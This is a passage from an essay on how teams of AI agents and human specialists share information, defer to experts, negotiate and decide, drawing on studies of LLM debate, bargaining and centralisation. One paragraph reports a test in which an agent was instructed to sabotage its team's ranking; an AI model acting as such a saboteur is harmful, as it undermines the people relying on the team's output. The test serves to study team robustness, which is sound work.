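Designers of AI systems often have several agents answer a question separately, read each other's answers, revise their own and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested which part of this procedure helps. According to the summary of its results in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), the vote produces nearly all the gains and the debate adds little.

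Suppose that five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each has an independent 70% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because the errors of one or two agents don't affect the outcome. Now suppose the agents talk first, and the only effect is that an agent sometimes adopts the answer of a randomly chosen colleague. Right and wrong answers both spread this way, and the share of agents with the right answer stays at 70% on average. If they continue until they all agree, they will agree on the right answer 70% of the time, which is worse than if they had voted at the start.

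Choi and colleagues prove a similar result for a more realistic model of debate, in which an agent's expected chance of being right does not change from one round to the next. Debate helps only if agents are more likely to move from a wrong answer to a right one than the reverse. This may happen if the right answer comes with an argument that others can check, such as a proof or a line from a fault log.

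In Pappu and colleagues' own experiments, debate did better than voting alone. They gave teams of four different models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4-mini with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of right answers. "Debate" is the procedure described above. In "discussion", the four agents talk freely for four rounds, then each gives a final answer and the majority wins.

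| Benchmark | Vote only | Debate | Discussion | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 83 | 87 | 86 | 86.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44 | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 14 | 26 | 28 | 29 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 61 | 70 | 63 | 73.5 |

Uneven abilities within the teams probably explain part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 was right 29% of the time on its own, and its three teammates between 12% and 15%. The weaker models can easily outvote the strongest, but in a debate it has a chance to persuade them. Debate beat the best single model on only two of the five benchmarks, by at most two percentage points, which could be due to chance with 100 questions per benchmark. A designer who knows which model is best could get about the same accuracy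 by using that model alone, at much lower cost.

### Finding the expert and using the expert

The best model overall is not the best on every question, so a team could in principle beat all of its members. Pappu and colleagues compared their teams with an ideal team that gives the right answer whenever at least one member has it. The real teams fell short of this ideal by 6.3% on MMLU Pro and by 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, with the other benchmarks in between. This standard is demanding because it gives the ideal team credit for every lucky guess. The teams scored at most two percentage points below the best single model on four benchmarks and about ten points below it on MATH-500.

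A team can fall short because it doesn't know which member to believe, or because it knows but doesn't follow that member. To separate these causes, Pappu and colleagues told some teams which agent had the most expertise on each question. Those teams scored 86% on MMLU Pro, 83% on GPQA Diamond, 60% on SimpleQA, 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and 75% on MATH-500. They beat the best single model on every benchmark except MMLU Pro, although that model had no such help.

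Pappu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using the expert. Their benchmark results only partly support this. Telling teams who the expert was closed more than half of the gap to the ideal team on three of the five benchmarks, which suggests that the main difficulty there was finding the expert. It closed less than half of the gap on Humanity's Last Exam and none on MMLU Pro.

The evidence is stronger in three exercises that psychologists designed for people. In the first, a team that has crash-landed on the moon ranks 15 items by how useful they are for survival. The second is similar but involves a fire on a yacht, and the third is a version of the student president task that Stasser and Titus used. Pappu and colleagues used four agents, running on the small models GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave one of them the relevant expert knowledge. The table shows how far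 each final ranking was from the correct one, so lower numbers are better.

| Exercise | Expert alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert made almost no difference in the two survival exercises, even though the agents had instructions to start from the expert's ranking and avoid averaging. Teams in which all four agents had the expert knowledge did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself did not cause the errors.

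The transcripts show that teams went wrong by compromising with the expert instead of deferring. In one moon exercise, some agents wanted to move a portable heater up the list. The expert objected that the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon, in spacesuits that control temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. In the moon and student president exercises, teams did worse when their members proposed more compromises like this and when the expert gave way more, and they did better when the others deferred more. The yacht exercise showed the same tendencies, but not clearly enough to rule out chance.

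Pappu and colleagues tried teams of two, four and eight agents, and found that larger teams compromised more and fell further behind their expert. Simple averaging would widen the gap in this way. If the expert ranks the heater 14th and everyone else ranks it sixth, the average is tenth in a team of two and seventh in a team of eight.

Groups of people usually do better at this. Pappu and colleagues cite experiments by Bonner, Baumann and Dalal (2002) and by Yetton and Bottger (1982), in which groups generally matched their best member once they knew who it was. Groups that don't know who the expert is usually beat their average member but not their best. Pappu and colleagues did not test people, so this comparison is between experiments with different procedures. They suspect that models compromise because training rewards them for being agreeable, but they did not test this.

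An automated search for better instructions narrowed the gap in the moon exercise, cutting the team's error from 23.2 to 16.8. But the best instructions it found were for the other agents to copy the expert exactly. An orchestrator that already knows which agent is the expert could use that agent's answer without a discussion.

One advantage of the habit of compromise is that it may protect a team from sabotage. In a separate test, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's results hardly suffered, perhaps because the other agents diluted the saboteur's opinion as they dilute an expert's. None of the agents in this test had expert knowledge, so it doesn't show how a team would cope with an expert and a saboteur at once. A designer who tells agents to defer more should at least check how the system decides which agents are experts.

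Pappu and colleagues also tested the arrangement most like the four leads, in which each agent is an expert on something different. When the agents were told who knew what, the team's error in the student president task was only 17% higher than that of an agent with all the facts, compared with 66% higher when they weren't told. In the moon exercise, the team's error was still more than twice that of an agent with all the facts. The models in these exercises are much less capable than those available at the end of 2026, which may defer more sensibly.

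### Discussing without having to agree

Agents may not need to agree if each can act separately. In *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement*, Wu and Ito (2025) simulated a team of drones responding to fires and other disasters on a grid of 100 cells. Each drone had its own agent, and many had distinct roles, such as delivering medical aid or supplies. The disasters moved and changed in severity, and reports about them sometimes conflicted. After a discussion, the agents either voted on one cell for all the drones to fly to, or each chose its own destination. Wu and Ito compared both arrangements with several simpler ones.

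| Arrangement | Disaster cells reached |
|---|---|
| Discuss, then choose separately | 95% |
| The same, but with identical roles | 89% |
| Choose separately without discussion | 84% |
| Choose at random | 75% |
| Discuss, vote and all go to one cell | 68% |
| A single agent | 63% |

The vote did worse than choosing at random because it sent every drone to the same cell, which is a bad plan when there are several fires, even if the cell is well chosen. This result reflects the task more than voting itself. It is more informative to compare drones that chose separately with and without discussion. Discussion raised coverage from 84% to 95%, although the drones didn't have to agree. A drone could hear that the others were heading for one fire and go to check a doubtful report of another.

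Some agreement was still useful. Coverage was highest when the drones were on average about two to three and a half steps from the most popular cell. It was below 80% when they all went to the same place, and it was also lower when they were very widely scattered. Letting agents discuss but choose separately also worked better than forcing them to make a common choice in two other simulations, one about containing misinformation and one about contributing to a public good.

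A company can use this approach only for choices that don't bind everyone. The product lead and the research lead can discuss their plans and then each decide how to use their own chips, but they can't separately decide how many of the 1,000 chips each of them gets.

### When no answer is right

Pappu and colleagues' questions and the yes-or-no voting example all have answers that researchers can mark right or wrong, so it makes sense to ask who the expert is and to count a compromise as a mistake. The results should apply fairly well to the factual parts of a dispute, such as how many chips overheat, but may not apply to a conflict of objectives, because no lead is an expert on how much next year's model is worth compared with this quarter's revenue.

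Deferring to an expert can even be a mistake in such a conflict. Suppose the infrastructure lead has worked out all the figures in the first section's table, and the others fully trust those figures. If they follow the lead's recommendation, they will choose the reduced training run, worth $29 million to the company. If they instead add up the figures themselves, they will choose the full run, worth $30 million. A specialist's recommendation reflects both their knowledge and their bias towards their own division, and the others have good reason to defer only to the knowledge.

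Compromise is also easier to justify when the objectives conflict. An agent that moves the heater halfway up the list as a compromise is ignoring evidence. But if research wants 1,000 chips for training and product wants to limit training to 300, settling on 650 may be a reasonable way to give weight to both objectives, provided 650 chips are enough for a useful run.

The surveys of human teams include decisions with no right answer. De Dreu and Weingart's category of decision-making teams covers exactly these, and its correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.20. In Yuan and colleagues' larger set of studies, the corresponding figure is only about −0.05. But good performance is hard to define for such a decision. If the company launches the product and makes $28 million, the finance lead and the research lead may still disagree about whether launching was the right choice,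 even after seeing all the results.

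## Can specialists negotiate a joint plan?

Settling on 650 chips because it is halfway between 1,000 and 300 is a compromise. In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), the American management thinker Mary Parker Follett described compromise as one of three ways to settle a conflict of objectives. In *domination*, one side wins. In *compromise*, each side gives something up so that work can continue. In *integration*, the sides find a solution that gives both what they really wanted.

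Follett once shared a small room in the Harvard library with someone who wanted the window open, while she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. Neither gave anything up, because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind off herself.

The dispute over chips may have a partial solution of this kind. Suppose the infrastructure lead insists on 300 spares and the product lead on 300 chips for customers. The same 300 chips can serve customers until they are needed to replace failed training chips. The infrastructure lead does not need the spares to sit idle, and losing a chip now and then only slows some customers' requests. The research lead, who wanted all 1,000 chips for training, still has to give up 300.

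To find such solutions, people have to say what they want. Follett thought compromise discourages this, because anyone who expects to concede something asks for too much at the start. In one wage dispute in Massachusetts, the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40, so the employers could not tell what the women thought they should get. Specialists acting in good faith can do the same. A research lead who needs 600 chips and expects head office to cut every request by a third will ask for 900.

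Follett also expected compromises not to last, because each side would later try to get the rest of what it wanted. She argued from examples rather than data, and claimed only that people could integrate more often than they do.

### Trading across issues

Even when no solution satisfies everyone, two sides can often do better than splitting every difference. Suppose research and product disagree about whether to reserve a cluster for research and about when to launch. Research values getting its way on the cluster at 8 points and on the date at 2, while product values the cluster at 2 and the date at 8. Both do better if research gets its way on the cluster and product gets its way on the date than if they split the difference on each.

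| Agreement | Research | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 5 | 5 |
| Research gets the cluster, product gets the date | 8 | 8 |
| Research gets its way on both | 10 | 0 |
| Product gets the cluster, research gets the date | 2 | 2 |

Research and product will miss the second agreement if they settle the cluster at one meeting and the date at another, or if neither knows which issue matters more to the other. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reviews the evidence on missed gains. Negotiators often assume that whatever helps the other side must hurt their own. A meta-analysis of 32 studies by Thompson and Hrebec (1996) found that in one in five agreements, both sides wanted the same outcome on an issue but did not choose it.

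This is partly because negotiators hide their priorities for fear that the other side will exploit them. Specialists acting in good faith have less to fear from one another, but a finance lead who admits having spare cash may still lose the money.

A trade that benefits both sides can hurt someone else. The finance lead, for example, may end up paying for the reserved cluster. The "backroom deals" for GPUs that Mark Chen described at OpenAI may be useful trades, but they might leave the researchers excluded from them worse off.

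### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible agreements. Write u₁ and u₂ for what the two sides get under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their *fallback*, meaning what they get if the talks fail. Among the agreements that leave neither side worse off than its fallback, the *Nash bargaining solution* is the one with the highest value of

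(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

If research and product both get nothing when the talks fail, splitting both issues scores 5 × 5 = 25, trading scores 8 × 8 = 64, and letting research have its way on both issues scores 0.

Nash also allowed the sides to choose between agreements by lottery, and proved that his rule is then the only one that meets four conditions. No other agreement may be better for one side than the chosen one without being worse for the other. Two sides in identical positions must get the same result. The choice must stay the same if one side's results are measured on a different scale, and also if an agreement that the rule would not have chosen is removed.

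If scores are simply added up, a finance lead who marks plans out of 20 instead of 10 can change the winner. The condition about scales prevents this. If the finance lead doubles every score, including the fallback's, all the products double and their order stays the same. However, the result now depends on the fallback.

Suppose research and product are dividing 1,000 chips, and each chip is worth the same to both. If they can't agree, they keep last quarter's allocation, which was 400 chips for research and 200 for product. The 400 new chips then sit idle. The Nash bargaining solution gives each side its fallback plus half of the idle chips, so research gets 600 and product gets 400. If last quarter's allocation had been 200 for research and 400 for product, product would get 600 and research 400.

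Good faith does not remove this effect. Suppose each lead also cares about the other's chips, as in the first section's formula with λ at 0.6. Both leads then prefer any division of the 1,000 chips to a breakdown, so the talks should rarely fail. But the Nash solution is still 600 and 400, as it is for every λ above one half. The Nash solution is a standard of reasonable agreement, so real negotiators may settle on a different division.

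The fallback also affects who needs persuading. In the first section's table of four plans, again with λ at 0.6, if the chips stay in reserve when the talks fail, everyone except the finance lead prefers the full training run to that outcome. Research could win the finance lead over by transferring slightly more than $2 million of its $14 million gain, for instance by postponing some hiring. If the launch goes ahead when the talks fail, the product lead objects instead, and winning them over would take slightly more than $3 million.

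The leads in these examples make no threats. Each honestly compares an offer with what would happen without an agreement, so whoever writes the default rule influences the result before the talks begin. If the default is a ruling by the chief executive, the leads will compare each offer with the ruling they expect.

### Programs that cooperate and still conflict

In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers in *distributed AI* built programs that each handled one part of a problem. *Organizing cooperative search among heterogeneous expert agents* (Lander and Lesser, 1993) describes agents that never deliberately mislead one another and will accept a solution that is not the best by their own standards. Lander and Lesser still expected conflict, because the agents would have inconsistent or incomplete knowledge, make wrong assumptions, use different methods and judge solutions by different criteria.

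One early method was *partial global planning*. Each program plans its own work, sends the others a rough outline of that plan, and combines the outlines it receives into a partial view of the joint plan. It then adjusts its own work to fit. Because messages take time and conditions change, these views can be out of date and inconsistent with each other. In Durfee and Lesser's *Using Partial Global Plans to Coordinate Distributed Problem Solvers*, the programs agreed on a consistent plan when they could, and otherwise acted on their own plans, which still allowed satisfactory cooperation. This suits work in which a mismatch causes only some duplicated effort. It would not help much with dividing chips, since two departments cannot both carry out plans to use the same chip.

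### Negotiated search, step by step

Lander and Lesser used a protocol called *negotiated search*, in which agents must agree on one design. They tested it on steam condensers, machines that turn steam back into water. One agent designed the pump, another the heat exchanger and a third the motor. The parts have to fit together. For example, the pump and the heat exchanger need the same water flow rate. A typical search runs as follows.

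1. The pump agent designs a pump that meets its own requirements and posts the design, including the flow rate, where all the agents can see it.
2. The heat exchanger agent tries to design a heat exchanger for that flow rate. It rates the result on a scale from infeasible to excellent and states whether it accepts it. Even if it does not, it posts the result, along with any requirement it had to break, such as a maximum flow.
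3. The pump agent takes the broken requirement into account and proposes a different pump. The system keeps the rejected design.
4. If several rounds of this produce nothing, an agent relaxes one of its requirements. Requirements carry information about how flexible they are, which helps the agent decide whether to give way. The heat exchanger agent might now accept designs that it rates as fair, having so far held out for good ones.
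5. The agents look again at the rejected designs. One of them may now be acceptable to everyone, although nobody has changed it.
6. The search ends when there are as many complete and acceptable designs as the user asked for.

People could copy the fifth step, because after a month of meetings the four leads may have forgotten a plan they rejected in the first week, even if it now meets everyone's requirements.

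Lander and Lesser varied which agents could make opening proposals and how many rounds an agent normally had to search before relaxing a requirement. The table shows the average cost of the three best designs.

| Agent making the opening proposals | Relaxing after 10 rounds | Relaxing after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pump agent | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Pump and heat exchanger agents | 1,644 | 1,600 |
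| Heat exchanger agent | 1,991 | 1,907 |

When only the heat exchanger agent made opening proposals, the designs were about a fifth more expensive and the search took 30 to 46 rounds, compared with 10 to 15 in the other arrangements. The pump's flow rate and pressure depend on each other through a calculation that the pump agent could not pass on. It could reject a bad combination but not say which ones would work, so the heat exchanger agent had to guess.

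Lander and Lesser conclude that the agent with the tightest requirements, and the least ability to explain them, should make the proposals. An infrastructure lead may know from experience which groups of chips run well together without being able to write down a rule. The lead would then do better to draft the division of the cluster and let the others object than to turn down their drafts one by one. The evidence comes from three agents and one kind of machine, but the reasoning doesn't depend on either. If two specialists both have requirements they can't explain, they are left with trial and error.

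In this work, compromise is a shortcut in which the agents adjust a single quantity, such as the price of a house, until both accept it. This works only if increasing the quantity always helps one side and hurts the other. Dividing chips between training and product meets this condition as long as every extra chip is useful.

### Changing what the other side wants

In negotiated search, agents give way when their searches fail. An argument might also persuade them. *Negotiation Between Distributed Agents in a Concurrent Engineering System* (Victor, 1993) describes a model by Katia Sycara in which agents design a turbine blade. The aerodynamics agent wants a longer blade to make the engine more efficient, and the structural agent wants a shorter one to lower the stress. Neither understands the other's calculations, but both can explain how a change affects efficiency and structural soundness,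 and so how well the engine will sell.

An agent that rejects a design gives its reasons and, if it can, a counterproposal. The other agent can then challenge its colleague's weights, by arguing that an issue matters less than the colleague thinks, or its colleague's beliefs, by arguing that the design does better on that issue than the colleague thinks. A research lead could likewise tell the finance lead that a cash cushion is less important this year, or that the training run will leave a bigger cushion than the finance lead expects.

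The computer scientist Mark Klein treated settling conflicts as a skill separate from knowledge of the subject. According to Victor, Klein studied people designing solar homes and office computer networks, then built a system that designed such networks. Its six agents covered available technology, security, reliability, vendors, expandability and economics. Each agent also had an identical component for resolving conflicts, with a list of 115 kinds of conflict arranged from general to specific.

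When two agents' requirements clash, the component finds the matching kinds of conflict and collects the general advice attached to them. It then questions the agents to turn this advice into specific suggestions. It tries the most promising suggestion first, preferring those that are more specific and change the design less. If none works, it tries the advice for a more general kind of conflict. For a clash over scarce chips, the general advice might be to find out who could use a substitute, so the component would ask each lead whether rented chips would do.

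The component's weak point is diagnosing why two agents disagree. To do this, it would need all the information that both agents have, so it has to rely on rough signs instead. A colleague who mediates between two department heads has the same problem.

*Towards a Systematic Repository of Knowledge About Managing Collaborative Design Conflicts* (Klein, 1999) divides the ways of handling conflict into anticipating, avoiding, detecting and resolving it. On Boeing's 767 freighter, which involved hundreds of teams, engineers often took days or months to discover that two design decisions were incompatible. They typically had to redo 25% to 30% of the design work, and by some estimates rushed rework cost up to 50 times as much as normal. Better negotiation would not have saved most of that money, because the engineers did not know their decisions conflicted.

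### LLM agents on a power grid

The older systems needed a programmer to write out each agent's requirements and responses, but LLM agents can make and answer proposals in ordinary language. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) had two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 share the diesel generators and batteries of a simulated power grid. One agent's goal was to minimise cost. For the hour tested, that called for running the generators at full power and discharging the batteries, because electricity from the wider grid was expensive. The other agent was responsible for resilience, which called for saving the diesel and charging the batteries.

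Although the agents served the same grid, their instructions were closer to those of opponents than colleagues, since each was to pursue its own objective and keep it private.

Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials and compared three methods. In the first, the agents negotiated directly. In the second, another LLM agent acted as mediator and suggested compromises. In the third, a fixed formula replaced the mediator. The formula averages the two agents' latest proposals, giving each agent the weight

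(distance of its first proposal from the last average) ÷ (distance of its latest proposal from the last average)

An agent that has halved its distance therefore counts twice as much as one that hasn't moved. The mediator used a similar system of weights. Both agents also had a tool that found the smallest sacrifice that would move them closer to the average. This encourages an agent to concede on the equipment that matters less to it.

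The table shows how well each agent did on average, where 1 is the best possible result for that agent and 0 the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods left both agents better off than the midpoint did, although the mediator barely improved the cost agent's result. The gains came from a trade across issues, in which the cost agent mostly gave up the diesel and the resilience agent let the batteries discharge a little.

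Agents negotiating directly reached deals that a central calculation could not have improved for one agent without hurting the other. But the results varied a lot between trials, and Poudel and colleagues found them less fair than the results of more structured methods. The averages don't show this, since the gap between the two agents' averages is widest with the mediator. Perhaps the uneven deals from direct negotiation favoured different agents in different trials and cancelled out.

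Poudel and colleagues describe one trial of each method in detail. The agents agreed after five rounds of direct negotiation and after nine rounds of mediation. With the formula, they had not agreed after ten rounds, and the system imposed the last weighted average. The resilience agent had conceded less and less because it would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them.

These results cover one hour of made-up demand and prices, and a single model. The comparison also depends on the need to keep the objectives private, because a program that knew both could have calculated the efficient deals directly, as Poudel and colleagues did to judge the results. Companies that build all their own agents usually have no reason to hide the objectives from the orchestrator.

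### Agreeing without talks

Sometimes agents can skip negotiation. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) simulated teams of two to six robots on a grid with obstacles. Each robot had to reach a different goal, with the last robot arriving as early as possible. Each used its own copy of the same language model to rank the goals, and the robots exchanged these rankings once. When several robots wanted the same goal, each named the robot that should get it, without discussion. If their answers differed, they tried once more, and if they still disagreed, the system chose at random.

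Suppose robot 1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while robot 2 is four steps from G and eight from H. Although robot 1 is closer to G, both robots arrive within five steps if robot 2 goes there, whereas robot 2 needs eight steps to reach H if robot 1 takes G. Two agents that understand this will both choose robot 2 for G.

Sinishaw and colleagues tested seven small models on 100 maps, five times each, which produced 8,511 conflicts. For comparison, they reran each trial with the same rankings and a fixed rule that the lowest-numbered robot wins. The table shows how often the agents agreed on the first attempt and the average number of steps the teams took.

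| Model | Agreed at first attempt | Steps with the fixed rule | Steps when agents chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.1 | 15.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.3 | 17.4 |

Teams finished sooner on average with every model when the agents chose their goals, and the number of trials that a team failed to finish fell from 37 to 9. The best possible assignment of goals would have taken 13.2 steps. But agreement was not enough for a good result. Although Qwen2.5-VL's agents agreed almost as often as Gemma's, they ranked the goals badly at the start, so they had more than twice as many conflicts to settle.

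The fixed rule is easy to beat because it ignores distances. The agents' prompts included the distances and each possible agreement's value to the team, so agents running a short program that picked the highest value would have agreed every time. A stronger test would make the agents work out these values themselves.

These robots were also closer to a team than the four leads are. They had the same objective, information and model, and each was told that the others were identical to it. Agents can probably skip discussion when a shared decision meets these conditions. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test different models, or copies of one model with different role prompts, and in either case the agents might name different winners.

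### A confidential intermediary

Yang and Nyarko tested an intermediary on people with opposed interests. They recruited 344 people online and paired them as buyer and seller of a web domain. Each person could earn a separate bonus of up to $3, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. In half of the experiment, the pair's agreement was final. In the other half, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then interviewed each side privately about its interests and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted it.

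Settling the price first makes it safer to be honest. A buyer who urgently needs the domain for a product launch will hide the deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can mention the deadline, and the seller may want a quick sale too. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment by Onderstal and Yang (2020) in which suppliers knew which project location a buyer valued most and chose whether to recommend it. Before an auction set the price, 42% of bidders recommended it, compared with 94% of the winners afterwards.

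Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. It left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and added other terms, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. These terms were rare in the agreements people had made by themselves. People who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7 on average, while the others averaged 4.9. Those with the intermediary also thought the agreement was fairer.

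Some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention, since the other group had no interview. Nobody measured what the added terms were worth either. The acceptance rate is still high compared with that of earlier software, which calculated improvements from preferences that people had entered before negotiating. Gettinger and colleagues (2016) studied 163 pairs with inefficient agreements, and only 21 improved them. People using such software had to reopen the negotiation with each other, whereas the LLM drafted the new agreement itself.

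A company could follow the same order, first settling how many chips each department gets and then asking each lead in confidence what else would help. A finance lead who would not admit to having spare cash during the argument over chips might do so afterwards. Colleagues might gain less from this than buyers and sellers do, because they may already have told each other most of what an intermediary could find out.

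AI agents usually need no such protection, because an orchestrator with access to every sub-agent's instructions can read each one's assigned goals and look for trades without interviewing them. Interviewing an agent or testing its choices would be more useful for identifying preferences it acquired in training, since those don't appear in its instructions.

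## Who should have the final say?

The four leads may still want different plans after sharing what they know, arguing and bargaining. A company can then let headquarters decide, or let the leads decide for their own divisions. Headquarters cares about the whole company but depends on the leads for information, which they may slant. The leads know their own divisions well but favour them. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, worked out when each arrangement does better.

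### Two divisions and two dates

Suppose research chooses when to finish a new AI model, and product chooses when to launch a service that uses it. Each lead knows the best date for their own division but not for the other. Count all dates in weeks after the planned date, and write d for the date a division ends up with and θ (theta) for its best date. The profits of research (1) and product (2) are

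π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

π₂ = K₂ − (d₂ − θ₂)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

K is the most a division can earn. The first squared term is the *adaptation loss* from missing the division's own best date. The second is the *coordination loss* from a gap between the two dates. The number δ (delta), which is zero or more, measures the need for coordination. At δ = 1, a one-week gap between the dates costs each division as much as missing its own best date by a week.

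Suppose δ is 1, research's best date is eight weeks late, and product's is on schedule. If each division keeps its own best date, the company loses 128. If both finish four weeks late, it loses 32. The smallest possible loss is 25.6, when research finishes 4.8 weeks late and product launches 3.2 weeks late.

The leads have the same own-division bias as in the first section. Research's lead maximises λπ₁ + (1 − λ)π₂ and product's lead maximises λπ₂ + (1 − λ)π₁, with λ between ½ and 1. Headquarters maximises π₁ + π₂. It knows only that each division's best date is equally likely to fall anywhere in some range, say from 16 weeks early to 16 weeks late.

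Under *centralisation*, both leads report to headquarters, which then sets both dates. Under *decentralisation*, the leads send each other messages, and then each sets their own date. Nobody can verify the messages, and the leads lose nothing by sending them.

### Why the leads exaggerate

Suppose again that research's best date is eight weeks late and δ is 1, and let λ be 0.6. Headquarters expects product to be on schedule, because early and late dates are equally likely. If headquarters believes a report of eight weeks, it will choose weeks 4.8 and 3.2. The research lead would rather have weeks 5.4 and 3.6, which headquarters would choose if it believed research needed nine weeks, so the lead has a reason to report nine.

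The research lead has a reason to exaggerate more to the product lead, who gives extra weight to product's own date. If the product lead expects research to finish very late, the product lead will postpone the launch further. In this case, the research lead wants the product lead to believe a finish date that is about ten weeks late.

In general, a lead whose best date is θ wants the listener to believe (1 + b)θ, where

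b = (2λ − 1)δ / (λ + δ) when the listener is headquarters

b = (2λ − 1)(λ + δ) / (λ(1 − λ) + δ) when the listener is the other lead

Both are zero at λ = ½, so unbiased leads would simply tell the truth.

If headquarters understands this, it won't take an exact figure at face value. If it takes a week off every report, the leads will add another week. The leads can credibly report only a range. In the model's most informative outcome, with the numbers above, research can report that its best date is 8 to 16 weeks late, 4 to 8, 2 to 4, and so on. Headquarters then assumes the middle of the range.

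These ranges remove the temptation to exaggerate. Suppose a lead's best date is exactly eight weeks late, and the lead wants headquarters to believe nine. Headquarters will assume 6 if the lead reports "4 to 8" and 12 if the lead reports "8 to 16". Both are three weeks from nine, so the lead gains nothing by choosing the higher range. A lead at seven weeks does better by reporting the lower range, which is the true one. The ranges are wider between research and product, where the top one runs from about 6 to 16 weeks.

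So headquarters isn't fooled, but it gets vague information. The next table shows what happens to a research lead with λ = 0.6, whose best date is eight weeks late, as the need for coordination grows. The last two columns show how much of the variance in research's best date remains after the listener hears the message.

| Need for coordination (δ) | Weeks research wants headquarters to believe | Weeks research wants product to believe | Variance left for headquarters | Variance left for product |
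|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 0.9% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 5.0% | 5.4% |

As coordination becomes more important, headquarters moves both dates closer to the average of the two reports and pays less attention to what suits each division. The leads expect this and exaggerate more. When the divisions report to each other instead, research has less need to exaggerate, because product becomes more willing to fit its launch around research's date. Headquarters still gets better information than the divisions give each other, but the advantage shrinks towards zero.

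The model leaves out any dislike of misleading a colleague. Many specialists acting in good faith would report eight weeks because it's true. But others may think that exaggerating a little helps the company, as with the Borda count.

### When do the divisions do better?

Headquarters always coordinates the two dates better, and the divisions always adapt better to their own conditions. To compare the totals, Alonso and colleagues calculate the expected loss per unit of the combined variance of the two best dates. Write S = b / (3 + 4b) for the share of variance left after a message, using the b for the relevant listener. The losses are

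Headquarters decides: A + (1 − A)S, where A = 2δ / (1 + 4δ)

Divisions decide: D + BS, where

D = 2δ(λ² + δ) / (λ + 2δ)²

B = δ²(4λ³ + 6λ²δ + 2δ² − λ²) / ((λ + δ)²(λ + 2δ)²)

A is the loss that remains even if headquarters knows everything, because no pair of dates can suit both divisions perfectly. At δ = 1, A is 0.400 and the other losses are as follows.

| Own-division bias (λ) | Headquarters decides | Divisions decide |
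|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.412 | 0.410 |
| 0.60 | 0.421 | 0.420 |
| 0.75 | 0.441 | 0.448 |
| 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.500 |

With this need for coordination, the divisions do better until λ reaches about 0.66. Alonso and colleagues also prove that when λ is between ½ and 17/28 (about 0.607), the divisions do better for every positive δ, however large. Leads with a small bias make nearly the right decisions themselves, so the main problem is lost information. Each lead knows one division's conditions perfectly, but headquarters knows neither division's exactly. As coordination becomes more important, the leads' reports to headquarters get vaguer and their messages to each other get clearer.

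With a stronger bias, headquarters does better only if the divisions' need to coordinate is also large enough. If there were only two leads instead of four, λ = 0.6 would put them just inside the range in which the divisions always do better.

The differences are small, though. At a bias of λ = 0.75, letting headquarters decide instead of the divisions reduces the loss by less than 0.007. Lowering the bias to 0.55 under headquarters control reduces it by about 0.03. A company with strongly biased leads may gain more by reducing their bias than by changing who decides.

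### What the model assumes away

The result depends heavily on the assumption that headquarters can't verify what it hears. If headquarters could read research's schedule for itself, it would do better than the divisions. Its loss would be 0.400, while the divisions would lose 0.402 at λ = 0.6 and 0.413 at λ = 0.75 even if they told each other everything, because they would still favour their own dates.

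Headquarters also can't commit in advance to how it will respond, for instance by promising to pay a lead for a modest report or to follow a rule that it will later want to break. Alonso and colleagues note that centralisation always does at least as well as decentralisation in the models where organisations can make such commitments. Their own model also allows only one round of messages, and more rounds might bring out more information.

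The assumption that headquarters is unbiased matters less. The results would be similar if headquarters somewhat favoured one division, as long as its goal was still a weighted average of the two leads' goals.

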